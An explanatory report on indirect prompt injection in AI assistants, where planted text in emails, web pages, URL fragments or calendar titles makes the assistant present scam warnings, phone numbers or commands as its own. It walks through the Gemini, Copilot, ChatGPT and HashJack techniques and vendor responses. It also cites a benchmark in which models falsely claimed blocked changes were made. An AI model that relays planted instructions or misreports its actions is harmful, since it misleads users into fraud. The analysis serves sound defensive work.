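# AI assistant replies that direct users to carry out an attacker's instructions

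## What a gateway controls, and why a reply to the user is not a controlled action

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants answer questions, and many also read their users' email, search the web and operate other software. Much of the text they process comes from strangers. A stranger who expects an assistant to process a message can include text meant for the assistant rather than the user. The assistant may then show its user a false security warning, a telephone number that the stranger answers, or a command to paste into a computer. This attack combines a weakness of language models with ordinary fraud. It is difficult for security software that controls what programs do to handle, because the user carries out the harmful step.

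### How outside text reaches the model

The developer of an assistant writes standing instructions for the model, known as the system prompt. When a user makes a request, the assistant's software joins these instructions, the request and any material the request calls for, such as an email or a web page, and passes them to the model together. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026), a study of instructions planted in documents, writes the result as

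y = M(S, Q, D ⊕ A)

where M is the model, S the system's policy, Q the user's question, D the outside document, A the text that an attacker has inserted into it, and y the response. The attacker controls nothing except the document, yet the response depends on everything inside the brackets. The study uses 191 pairings of a document with a question, and its planted instructions have three goals: to add a marker after the answer, to force the answer into a set format, or to replace it with "You are attacked!". All three goals concern the words of the reply.

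Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user or the operator may have written. Indirect prompt injection is the planting of text in that content so that the model does what the planter wants instead of what the user asked. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to separate this attack from cases where users themselves type hostile instructions. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an employer's system asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the CV contains a line ordering the model to call this candidate the best fit. If the model obeys, a recruiter who reads the recommendation and believes it gives the candidate extra attention.

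Other kinds of software have largely solved the underlying problem. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recalls that a redesign removed the weakness by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases have parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never runs a user's input as a command. Language models have no separate channel for commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained that inside the model there is only the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Developers can mark where an outside document begins and ends and instruct the model to ignore any orders in it, but those markings and instructions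 are more text in the same sequence.

Training has nonetheless made the attack much harder. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 model failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. On a more general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes another of its models, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. These are large gains for anyone who receives a planted email, but a designer cannot rely on a measured rate the way a database designer relies on a parameterised query. David C therefore advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

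### Tool calls, gateways and the reference monitor

A model on its own produces only text, so it needs tools to act. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes how a model uses them under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The assistant's software receives a list of available tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The software sends this structured request, the tool call, to a server, which executes it. The protocol includes no check on whether this assistant may use this tool, with these inputs, at this moment.

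A gateway supplies that check by sitting between the model and the outside world and allowing, blocking or altering what passes through. Microsoft's version, the Agent Governance Toolkit, compares each tool call with written rules, then allows it, denies it or holds it for a person's approval. Microsoft bases its argument for a separate layer partly on an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. The rate of policy violations was 26.67% when safety instructions in the prompt were the only protection.

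The idea goes back to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to reach. Anderson set three requirements for it.

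- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The monitor runs on every access, including accesses by the operating system itself.
- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test it fully.

Smallness was required because operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate a whole one. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement about every access into a general design principle, which they named complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

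Designers of tool gateways now borrow these standards directly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor that is the only path between the model and its tools, runs as a separate process, and applies four layers of fixed rules, any one of which can stop a call. Being the only path matters because, as *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) points out, an agent (an assistant that acts through tools) can bypass the boundary if it holds its own credentials for the service behind it. Where no such bypass exists, the protection is strong. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026) aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately, including when an attacker controls the model.

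That strength depends on what counts as an access. For Saltzer and Schroeder, protection meant controlling how executing programs reach stored information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines a monitor for agents whose decision function takes the monitor's current state, a tool, and a list of values for that tool. A sentence on the user's screen is not a tool with values, so the function does not cover it. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit "governs agent actions, not model outputs", and its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* adds that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning.

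A developer could close part of this gap by making "show this text to the user" a tool like any other, so that every reply passes through the gateway. But the gateway would control only whether the text is displayed. The user would make the payment or change the password later, in another system where they are authorized to do so. Saltzer and Schroeder described control that continues after release as "putting strings on information". Their familiar example was the "Top Secret" stamp on a military document, which works because people who ignore it risk severe penalties. They wrote that computer systems that could enforce such strings were rare and incomplete.

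### One password reset, two routes

In an invented example, Maya's employer gives her an assistant that can read her mail and call a tool named reset_password. An attacker who wants access to her account sends her an email with planted text. Maya then asks the assistant to summarize her new mail.

Suppose the planted text instructs the model to reset Maya's password and send the reset code to an outside address. The model issues the call, but the gateway denies it because company policy lets reset codes go only to the phone number on file. Her password stays the same, and the log records the attempt.

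Now suppose the planted text orders the model to end its summary with a warning that Maya's password expires today and that, to keep her access, she should ring the help desk on 555-0142 and read out the code she receives. (Google's Gemini produced a similar warning, including a phone number, in a demonstration published in *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025).) The model's only tool call is the one that fetched the mail, which policy allows. When Maya rings the number, the attacker answers and requests a password reset on the company's ordinary login page. The company texts a code to her phone number on file, as policy requires. Maya reads it out, and the attacker uses it to set a new password.

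The gateway made no mistake on either route. On the telephone route nothing forbidden ever reached it.

Maya's telephone call, and the reset it led to, are a user-carried effect: a change in the world made by the user because the assistant's reply told them to make it. Let C be the set of tool calls that a deployment issues and R the set of replies it gives. Write T(C) for the changes that follow when software executes the calls, and U(R) for the changes that users make because of the replies. The total effects of the deployment are then

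E = T(C) ∪ U(R)

A gateway with policy P lets through only the permitted calls, C_P, which leaves

E_P = T(C_P) ∪ U(R)

The term for users is the same in both lines. A policy that denied every call that changes anything would empty the tool term but leave the user term unchanged. A gateway can influence R indirectly by refusing to fetch a page that contains planted text, but an assistant that may not open incoming mail cannot summarise it either. No one would want U(R) to be empty, because people ask assistants for advice in order to act on it. For example, ringing a restaurant at a number the assistant found is a user-carried effect.

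Researchers have begun to distinguish attacks that act through tool calls from attacks that act through replies, though their categories don't always match what a gateway covers. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues wrote that a compromised model can either misuse its tools or influence the user directly. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Google DeepMind describe "human-in-the-loop traps", in which an agent repeats ransomware commands to its user as if they were repair instructions. The benchmark *PIArena* (2026) includes a sample injection that instructs the model to send the user to a website for the latest information. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, groups altered tool inputs and altered replies under "content-only manipulation". A gateway rule can catch an altered payee or amount because it arrives inside a tool call, but the gateway never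 receives the altered reply.

Approval prompts fall between controlled actions and replies to the user. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a software security project's list of risks, includes "human-agent trust exploitation", in which polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. In these cases the gateway does hold the call until a person approves it, but the person has been misled. *OWASP ASI09*, an account of the same entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, stresses the effect on later investigation, because the person performs the final, audited action and the agent's part in it is hidden. Maya's employer would have the same trouble, because its records show a reset with a valid code.

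### Honest errors and leaking links

Assistants also mislead people when nobody is attacking. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) put a gateway between models and simulated business software and had it block every attempt to change anything, in most tasks by returning an error. The most common violation was models falsely telling the user or a customer that the change had been made. A person may act on that claim and come to harm, and the gateway does not prevent this, just as it did not protect Maya. Unlike in an attack, the model made up the false claim itself. A support number that a model invents will usually be dead or belong to a bystander, whereas a planted number connects the user to an attacker with a prepared script. Better accuracy reduces the model's own false claims but may do little against planted ones, because a model can copy the attacker's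 number from the email exactly.

Data leaks through links and images are a separate matter. The planted text gets the model to put private data into a web address and include it in the reply as an image or a link. When the assistant's window loads the image, or the user clicks the link, the request carries the data to the attacker's server. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify EchoLeak, a 2025 case of silent data theft through a workplace assistant, as hijacking of an agent's goals rather than exploitation of trust. Software sends the stolen data, even when a person's click triggers it, so software can also refuse to send it, for instance by not loading images from unknown sites. It has no comparable way to stop a phone call that Maya decides to make.

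### Where a check could sit

Between the attacker's email and Maya's telephone call there are five places for a check.

| Place | What a check there can examine or change |
|---|---|
| Content | The email or page before the model processes it, including text that a human reader cannot see |
| Model | Whether the model follows instructions that arrive inside outside content |
| Reply | The finished text, including any phone numbers, links, commands and warnings in it |
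| Display | How the screen presents the reply, such as a source label marking which words came from which sender |
| Act | The call, the pasted command or the reset itself, in the system where it takes effect |

Existing products cover this path unevenly. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a newer part of the same toolkit, defines eight points where a policy can intervene. Two of them are the return of a tool's output, before it enters the model's context, and the final response, before it leaves the agent. A company that uses both can inspect the planted text and the warning it produces, which a gateway limited to tool calls cannot do. The only later point is the agent's shutdown, where the policy handles logs and audit. By then Maya may already be on the phone, and the next system able to stop the reset is her employer's login page, which has no record that an assistant was involved.

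## How hidden text becomes a warning in the assistant's own voice

In July 2025, Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI products, published a method for making Google's Gemini add a false security warning to an email summary. An outside researcher discovered the method, and Figueroa described it for 0DIN. It worked on Gemini for Workspace, the version built into Gmail and Google's office software. The attack needed one email and one click, and Gemini took no action beyond writing the summary.

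### The Gemini email summary

The attacker writes an email in HTML, which lets the sender control how the text looks. After the ordinary text, the attacker adds a passage in white letters with a font size of zero, enclosed in a tag named "Admin". In it, the attacker addresses Gemini by name and tells it to end its response with a particular warning. The email has no link or attachment, so spam filters do not flag it.

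The recipient opens the email, sees the ordinary text with blank space after it, and clicks "Summarize this email". Gemini receives the email's underlying HTML, where the white color and zero font size are only formatting codes, so it can read the hidden words as easily as the rest. Gemini writes its summary and then adds the attacker's warning word for word. According to the warning, someone has compromised the recipient's Gmail password, and the recipient should call a phone number and quote a reference code.

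The invisible styling hides the instruction from the recipient, and the Admin tag is meant to make the model more likely to obey it. Figueroa believes that Gemini gave text inside the tag a higher priority. That may be right, but Figueroa published no comparison with an untagged version, and later attacks on other assistants worked without such a tag.

Google responded publicly in general terms. In Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*, a spokesperson cited "numerous strong defences" and continuing exercises that train the models against such attacks. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google also said that Gemini removes suspicious links from its summaries, but this would not have affected the published example, which had a telephone number and no link. Johnivan (2025) noted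 in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries* that Dark Reading had reported that some of Google's safeguards were not yet fully in place.

Google said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real people, according to Tom's Guide. Johnivan adds that neither 0DIN nor the researcher who found the flaw knew of a verified case. These statements are limited evidence that no attacks occurred, because a victim would have little reason to connect the fraud with Gemini. Someone who loses money to a fake support line will probably report a telephone scam, and the email still in their inbox looks harmless.

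### Copilot in Outlook and Teams

Eight months later, the security company Permiso published tests of the same idea on Microsoft Copilot. Its *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where an office worker can ask Copilot to summarize an email: a "Summarize" button at the top of the message in Outlook, a Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot inside Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

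Permiso first tested a short email with added text that instructed Copilot to print a meaningless phrase. Copilot treated the text as suspicious and refused to summarize the message. When the testers surrounded a similar instruction with more legitimate business content, the results depended on where Copilot was used. The Summarize button often produced a normal summary but sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused to answer, though it complied in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most compliant of the three, giving an ordinary summary followed by the attacker's words.

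Permiso does not explain why the longer emails worked better. One possible reason is that a filter that judges a whole message is less likely to flag it when the instruction is only a small part of it. Permiso also gives no success rates, so its tests show that each behavior occurred and roughly how the three places compared, but not how often an attack would succeed. The differences are hard for users to see because all three carry the name Copilot, so a worker who gets a refusal in Outlook may try again in Teams.

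The next test replaced the meaningless phrase with a security alert. Copilot ended its summary with a call-to-action section that reported a sign-in from an unrecognized device and included a link for securing the account. As in the Gemini case, styling could hide the instruction from the email's reader.

In another test, the planted instruction went beyond false text by asking Copilot to look up recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link. Permiso observed Copilot doing so. Clicking that link would leak the messages. Software can block such a leak, and the leak strongly influenced how Microsoft described the flaw.

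### Web pages, addresses and calendar titles

An attacker who plants instructions in a web page needs only a visitor, whereas an email must first get past a mail filter and reach its victim. In May 2026, Permiso's *ChatGPhish* described a test in which a user opened a web page in the Firefox browser and chose the option to have ChatGPT summarize it. The testers had added text to the page posing as a mandatory format for the summary. ChatGPT summarized the page correctly and then, following the format, told the user that a new device had joined their account and gave a link to click. The method worked on a project page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and on an ordinary web page hosted by Permiso. Firefox was not at fault because it only passed along the page's content.

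ChatGPT's window made the forged alert more useful to an attacker. It turned addresses from the page into live links without labeling them as coming from outside, and it automatically loaded images from the attacker's server. Permiso used the image loading to place a QR code in the reply, next to the account alert. A QR code moves the victim from the computer to a phone. On the computer, a user can hover over a link to see where it leads, the company's security software can block a known bad address, and a password manager won't fill in a password on the wrong site. None of these checks applies when the user scans the code with a phone, because the computer never handles the code's address as a link.

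The attack that Cato Networks, a network security company, named HashJack doesn't require a planted page. A web address can end with a # followed by a short piece of text called a fragment, which ordinarily tells the browser which part of the page to show. Browsers do not send the fragment to the website, but Simonovich (2025) found in *HashJack* that several browsers with built-in assistants included the whole address, including the fragment, in the text they gave to the model. An attacker can therefore take a bank's real address, add instructions after the #, and distribute the result as a link.

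A victim who follows that link reaches the bank's real, unaltered site. When the victim asks the assistant about the bank's new services, the reply includes a security alert with a false support number or an invitation to a WhatsApp chat. Simonovich tested this on demonstration sites, not the sites of real banks. The false text appeared in all three vulnerable assistants: Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome. Edge asked the user to confirm before opening a link, and Chrome often changed the link into a Google search, but neither precaution applies to a phone number that the user dials by hand.

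The same technique produced false market news, a false medicine dose and directions for installing malicious software. It failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Simonovich told Help Net Security that Claude for Chrome had no direct access to the fragment (*New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*).

When an assistant reads its reply aloud, the user hears planted text in the same voice as real information and loses the last visible clue to where each sentence came from. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack that hides an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add the event without asking. When the victim later asks Gemini about the week's appointments, Gemini fetches the titles, and the instruction enters the conversation. In one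 demonstration, Google Assistant, which ran on Gemini, then read out the real appointments, a false medical diagnosis and abuse.

Another of their invitations delayed the effect of the planted text. Gemini listed the appointments normally, then waited until the user thanked it to recommend investing in a particular crowdfunding project, with a link. By then the user had no obvious reason to connect the recommendation with a calendar entry. Most of the 14 attacks in the study used Gemini's tools, for example to open a window in a connected home or start a Zoom call. A gateway could block those actions, but not the spoken diagnosis or the investment advice.

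### Trust transfer

These attacks all give planted text the credibility of the assistant that repeats it, which Permiso calls "trust transfer." People have learned to be suspicious of emails, but they are much less suspicious of a summary panel their employer installed.

The loss of attribution explains much of the effect. Suppose the email to Maya, the employee in the earlier example, had openly said that her password was about to expire and gave a number to call. A faithful summary would attribute the claim and the number to the sender, and Maya could then ask who the sender is and why a stranger knows about her password. In the injected version, the assistant doesn't attribute the claim to anyone. It appears to be something the assistant noticed about her account, which is plausible because the assistant has access to it.

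The summary omits the sender and other clues that might expose a fraudulent email, such as an odd address, clumsy wording or a warning from the mail program. It is formatted like every other summary. Unlike an unexpected email, it is also something the user asked for. HashJack adds the credibility of a genuine website, since the victim can confirm the site's name in the address bar.

Nassi and colleagues make a similar argument about voice assistants. They expect people to trust a link from Google's assistant more than one from a text message or email. This is reasonable and fits how people generally treat messages from a familiar source. But the researchers in these reports examined only what the assistants displayed or spoke, and none measured how a group of users reacted to it.

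### Which steps the researchers demonstrated

The number of people an attack harms depends on several steps in succession. Let N be the number of people who receive the planted content, s the share of them who ask for a summary, m the share of those summaries that include the false warning, and u the share of readers who then do what it says. The expected number of victims is

V = N × s × m × u

These demonstrations prove only that m was above zero for particular products on particular dates. None of the reports estimates s or documents a real user following the attacker's instructions, so u is unknown.

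As a hypothetical example, if an attacker sends 100,000 emails, one in ten is summarized, one summary in ten includes the warning, and one in a hundred people who read the warning calls, the attacker will receive ten calls. If better training reduces the share of summaries that include the warning to one in a hundred, the attacker will still receive one call, and each extra email costs almost nothing to send. Figueroa reports a "moderate" rating for the Gemini attack because it scales through bulk mail but still needs the user's cooperation. With HashJack, the assistant probably reads the hidden text for a smaller share of targets, because the victim must open a special link and then ask the assistant a question. Simonovich told Help Net Security that widespread use was unlikely for this reason.

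Nassi and colleagues tried to account for the human step in a formal risk score, which they adapted from a standard for car security. They rate each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors: equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. A higher rating means an easier attack, and the likelihood is the average. By the ratings they describe for most of their attacks, it comes to

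(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which they call "very likely". Phishing scores 0 for user interaction because the victim has to provide information, and its average falls to 13/6, or about 2.17. That is still "likely", and together with a critical privacy impact it gives phishing a risk of "very high".

Averaging is a poor way to score a step that the whole attack depends on. In the product above, V is zero if nobody obeys, however cheap the equipment. In the average, a refusal by every user would lower the attack's score by a third of a point. The phishing score also rests on less evidence than the others, since the researchers did not carry out a phishing attack. They reasoned that if Gemini would present a crowdfunding link, it would also present a link to a page that steals passwords. That inference is sound for the reply itself, and Permiso's alerts later supported it on other assistants,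 but it doesn't show whether anyone would type in a password. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts, as ethics required.

Permiso drew the same distinction in its Copilot report. It said it had confirmed the altered summary and the retrieval of Teams messages in testing, but described the full theft, in which a user clicks and the data leaves, as confirmed "conceptually". Official records for the Copilot flaw show no sign of real attacks either. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the public entry with later additions, includes a March 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed exploitation as "none". A statistical estimate from November 14, 2026 put the probability of exploitation in the following month at about 0.5%. However, such records track technical attacks on software and would probably not include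 a case in which someone called a fake help desk.

### How the vendors classed the reports

The companies that received these reports gave very different answers, sometimes to the same finding.

| Report | Vendor and product | Vendor's classification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations (Nassi and colleagues) | Google, Gemini assistants | Accepted through its AI vulnerability programme | New defenses before publication in 2025 |
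| HashJack (Simonovich) | Google, Gemini for Chrome | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" | Unresolved on November 25, 2025 |
| HashJack | Microsoft, Copilot for Edge | Confirmed | Fix reported October 27, 2025 |
| HashJack | Perplexity, Comet | "Not Applicable", later critical | Final fix November 18, 2025 |
| Email summaries (Permiso) | Microsoft, Copilot | CVE-2026-26133, high severity | Fix complete March 11, 2026 |
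| Page summaries (Permiso) | OpenAI, ChatGPT | "Not Reproducible", "Not Applicable", then duplicate | No fix listed by May 29, 2026 |

Google's response to HashJack was the most principled of the refusals. Simonovich told Help Net Security that Google does not regard control over a model's output, or even harmful instructions in it, as a security vulnerability. Google considers the effect social engineering (manipulating a person) and sees no broken security boundary. The report also described Chrome sometimes failing to convert the assistant's links into searches, which Google accepted as a minor bug.

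That position is hard to reconcile with some of Google's other conduct. A Google help page on Gemini in Workspace describes prompt injection as a security threat and defines it as an attempt to draw an unintended or harmful response from an AI tool, including cases where the attacker shares malicious content with the user. The false support number fits that definition. Google also treated the calendar study as a priority, adding confirmations for sensitive operations, better detection of suspicious links and a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in content. Google probably responded differently because the calendar attacks could open windows and delete appointments, while Simonovich obtained only text and links in Gemini for Chrome.

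Perplexity may have reversed its decision for a similar reason, since Comet was the only vulnerable assistant that could send a user's account details to an attacker in the background. Bugcrowd, which handled Perplexity's reports, closed the case in August 2025 because it could not identify a security impact. It reopened the case after Simonovich sent more scenarios, and in October Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the report and rated the flaw critical. Microsoft is an exception, because it fixed the problem even though its Edge assistant produced only misleading text and links that needed confirmation in the tests. According to Help Net Security, version 142 of each browser included the fix.

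Microsoft received the later Copilot report on January 23, 2026, reproduced the behavior within five days and finished distributing a fix after about seven weeks. It also issued a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but the entry describes something narrower than Permiso's headline finding. Microsoft's description, as reproduced by GCVE, covers command injection that lets an attacker "disclose information over a network" and doesn't mention the false security alert. The severity score of 7.1 out of 10 combines a high impact on confidentiality with a low impact on integrity, the measure for unauthorized changes to data.

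The CVE is therefore good evidence that Microsoft considers a leak of Teams messages through a summary a vulnerability, but much weaker evidence that it would issue a CVE for a summary that tells the user to call a stranger. The fix also suggests this distinction, because Permiso reports that Microsoft traced the problem partly to how some programs displayed content and handled links, and a phone number in plain text may not depend on either. Microsoft last updated the entry in June 2026, and the affected products listed are mostly the Android and iPhone versions of its office programs.

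OpenAI's view is less clear from how it classified Permiso's reports. It rejected the first on April 30, 2026 because the instructions for reproducing the problem were insufficient. Permiso sent a fuller version the next day, which OpenAI first classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate, meaning that someone else had already reported the issue. The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI knew of the problem before Permiso reported it, but Permiso's account mentions no explanation or fix from the company.

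### Whether persuasive text is a security flaw

Security teams have practical reasons not to call these replies vulnerabilities. A conventional vulnerability lets an attacker do something that the system's rules forbid, such as reading another person's files, and an engineer can test whether a repair prevents it. Systems have no comparable rule against misleading sentences. Models make false statements without any attacker, and if each one counted as a vulnerability, the category would no longer help teams decide what to repair first. The user can also ignore the advice. Software companies have long treated a person's decision to trust a fraudulent message as outside the system they protect, and an email program that displays a fraudulent email has not malfunctioned.

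An email program displays a fraudster's message under the fraudster's address, while a compromised assistant presents the fraudster's words as its own. The recipient cannot correct for this, since the instruction may be invisible and the reply has no label showing its source, but the vendor can. Microsoft and Perplexity both repaired HashJack without having to decide which sentences are too persuasive, and Claude for Chrome avoided it because its design kept the URL fragment away from the model.

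OWASP agrees with those who consider manipulation of the user a security matter. Its list of risks for AI agents, which OWASP (2025) says it developed with more than 100 experts, ranks human-agent trust exploitation ninth. *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, a description of the entry by the training company SecureFlag, includes the example of a programmer who pastes a harmful command. A separate OWASP threat catalogue describes an example closer to the cases here. Under "human manipulation", it describes an attacker who makes an assistant tell its user to click a false security update, after which the user loses the account.

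The catalogue recommends limiting an assistant's ability to print links and having another model filter manipulated responses. The advice about links would have helped against Permiso's alerts but not against the telephone number in the Gemini summary. OWASP's evidence for the risk is also thin. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced the list, they attached a named incident or demonstration to six of its ten entries, but not to trust exploitation. The list advises designers to plan for a risk, but it does not commit any vendor to repairing a particular product or paying the person who reports the flaw.

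Much of the disagreement comes from treating two events as one. A stranger's text adds an unattributed warning to the assistant's reply, and the user then believes the warning. No vendor can guarantee what a user will believe, but an engineer can test, without involving a user, whether the product allows the insertion. The insertion is an integrity failure in the ordinary security sense, because someone without authority has altered what the assistant presents as its own statement. Google's objection addresses only the user's belief. A vendor that accepted this would still find email harder to fix than HashJack, because an assistant needs the text of an email but not the fragment of a web address.

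## Phone numbers and commands: how the effect leaves the assistant

An attacker gains nothing from a false warning until the user acts on it. If the warning contains a link, as Permiso's alerts did, the browser can still block it. Phone numbers and commands avoid most of that protection, and criminals were already using both before assistants began to repeat them. In callback phishing, the attacker persuades the victim to call a phone number, then extracts passwords, money or remote access during the call. In ClickFix scams, the attacker persuades the victim to copy a command and run it on their own computer, usually by presenting it as a fix or verification step.

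### What happens on the call

Security software on an office computer examines links, files and network requests. A telephone number in a reply contains no code to analyze, and displaying it sends nothing to the attacker, so a filter could recognize it as fraudulent only with information about who answers it. The user then dials, often on a personal phone, and the employer's mail and web filters do not cover the call. The false support numbers in the HashJack tests gave the attacker the same advantage.

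CYJAX, a threat intelligence company that found more than 154 web addresses posing as support pages for 14 airlines, points out that the victim makes the call in this scam. This also helps the attacker, because people who believe they have called an airline expect to give a booking reference, a name and a card number. In an ordinary telephone scam, a stranger calls the victim, who may well hang up.

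*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a call made by Marcia Hannon, who was arranging flights for six travelers in their 70s and 80s. A schedule change by Swiss International Air Lines had made their connection in Zurich too tight. The phone number on the tickets didn't work, and the airline's chat window showed 47 people ahead of her, so she searched Google and called the number it displayed. A man answered immediately, offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones, and told her she only needed to sign a card authorization form. The form came by email with the airline's logo. Moments after she approved the charge, American Express notified her that WHOP, a digital marketplace with no connection to the airline, had billed her card $4,500.

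The number came from Google's search page, though not necessarily from its AI summary, so the case is better evidence about the call than about the assistant. The attacker got a signed authorization, which makes a charge look legitimate to a card company. To get it, he had to send an email, which a mail filter could in principle have examined. But Hannon was waiting for the email because the man on the phone had told her to expect it. In the invented case of Maya, she reads a code aloud, so there is no message for a filter to examine.

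Other callers lose money without an obvious theft. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), some fraudulent call centers offer to help with the customer's actual request but charge far more than the official rate. A customer who gets a valid ticket may never learn that the agent did not work for the airline.

### Fraudulent support numbers in AI answers

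Willison (2024) describes an early case in which a man found a suspicious number for Facebook support through Google and asked Meta's own chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. The model had invented the confirmation rather than repeating planted text.

By December 2025 scammers were getting their own phone numbers into AI answers. Aurascape, an AI security company, reported what it believes is the first real campaign to do this with fraudulent airline numbers. Its researchers asked an assistant for the official Emirates reservations number and received a scam call center's number, which the assistant described as the official hotline. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, also returned several fraudulent numbers for Emirates,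 with booking instructions.

The scammers get these numbers into answers by targeting the search that the assistant runs before it answers. They upload documents to hacked government and university websites, and fill YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names and the same telephone number. Much of the text consists of short questions and answers, which a model can easily quote. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* identifies the assistant in the Emirates test as Perplexity and adds that Google's AI Overview cited ten sources for its false answer. Agreement among sources is not evidence that a number is correct when one group has planted it in all of them.

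Globes reported a wider campaign in September 2026. Three Israeli researchers had built a system that detected active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including airlines, travel platforms and banks. Scammers targeted all of these brands, but assistants did not necessarily give out a false number for each one. Thousands of new posts appear each day, and AI systems continue to get the false numbers from archived copies after a website deletes the original. Some posts break up the digits with emojis or unusual characters, which get the number past filters but leave it readable to a model.

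At least one victim's loss leads back to an AI answer. In *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*, Jacobs reports that Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas real estate broker, got a number from Google's AI Overview when he wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise. Fraudulent charges appeared on his credit card within 24 hours.

Aurascape is right that these cases are not prompt injection. The model finds a telephone number, as the user asked, but the number is false. The planted page needs no hidden text or instructions to the model, so a detector that looks for such instructions finds nothing. The result for a person who calls the number is the same as with prompt injection. Google told the Israeli researchers that misleading AI-generated information was out of scope for its vulnerability rewards. OpenAI closed their report as not reproducible because a model's answers vary from one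 query to the next. It had first given Permiso's report the same classification.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often a request for a support number leads to a scammer. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* checked seven models' answers to 178 prompts against the brands' own customer service pages. A number that doesn't match may be out of date, so the 36% measures error and is probably far above the rate of fraud. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test of links rather than phone numbers, in which risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

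### From a pasted command to an infected Mac

A command takes effect on the user's own computer when the user pastes it into a terminal (a window for typing instructions to the operating system) and presses Enter. The operating system runs it with the user's permissions, as if the user had written it, so the command can read and change whatever the user can.

Security researchers at Huntress traced this sequence in real infections in December 2025. Their report, *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, begins with a December 5 alert about Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS, a program that steals data from Macs. The victim had searched Google for how to clear disk space. Links to a ChatGPT conversation and a Grok conversation, both on the companies' real websites, appeared near the top of the results. The victim opened the ChatGPT conversation, read polite numbered steps with assurances that the steps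 would not touch personal data, and ran the command in them. The command fetched and ran a script from a web address that was encoded, making it unreadable to most people.

The Mac's download checks did not stop this attack. macOS normally puts a quarantine mark on newly downloaded files, which lets Gatekeeper, its built-in check on new software, warn the user before an unknown application opens. But the download tool in the pasted command does not add the mark, and Gatekeeper does not inspect scripts or single lines that a user runs in the terminal, so the victim saw no warning. The attackers' script also included a step to remove the quarantine mark from a later file, which Huntress considers unnecessary for the same reason.

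The attackers wanted more access than the user's own permissions gave them, so the script asked for the "System Password" in a prompt that was not a genuine macOS dialog and silently checked whether the password was correct. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a similar infection in which the request reappears until the user enters the right password. Entering it was the victim's second mistake, and it let the script run commands with full administrative control.

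AMOS collects saved passwords, browser cookies, documents and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets, and sends them to the attackers. In the Huntress case, it also looked for two wallet applications and replaced them with copies that prompted the owner for the recovery phrase, the list of words that gives control of the money. A background script restarted the malware within a second if anything stopped it, and ran again after each reboot. Kaspersky also found a backdoor that let the attackers control the computer remotely.

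### Who wrote the shared conversations

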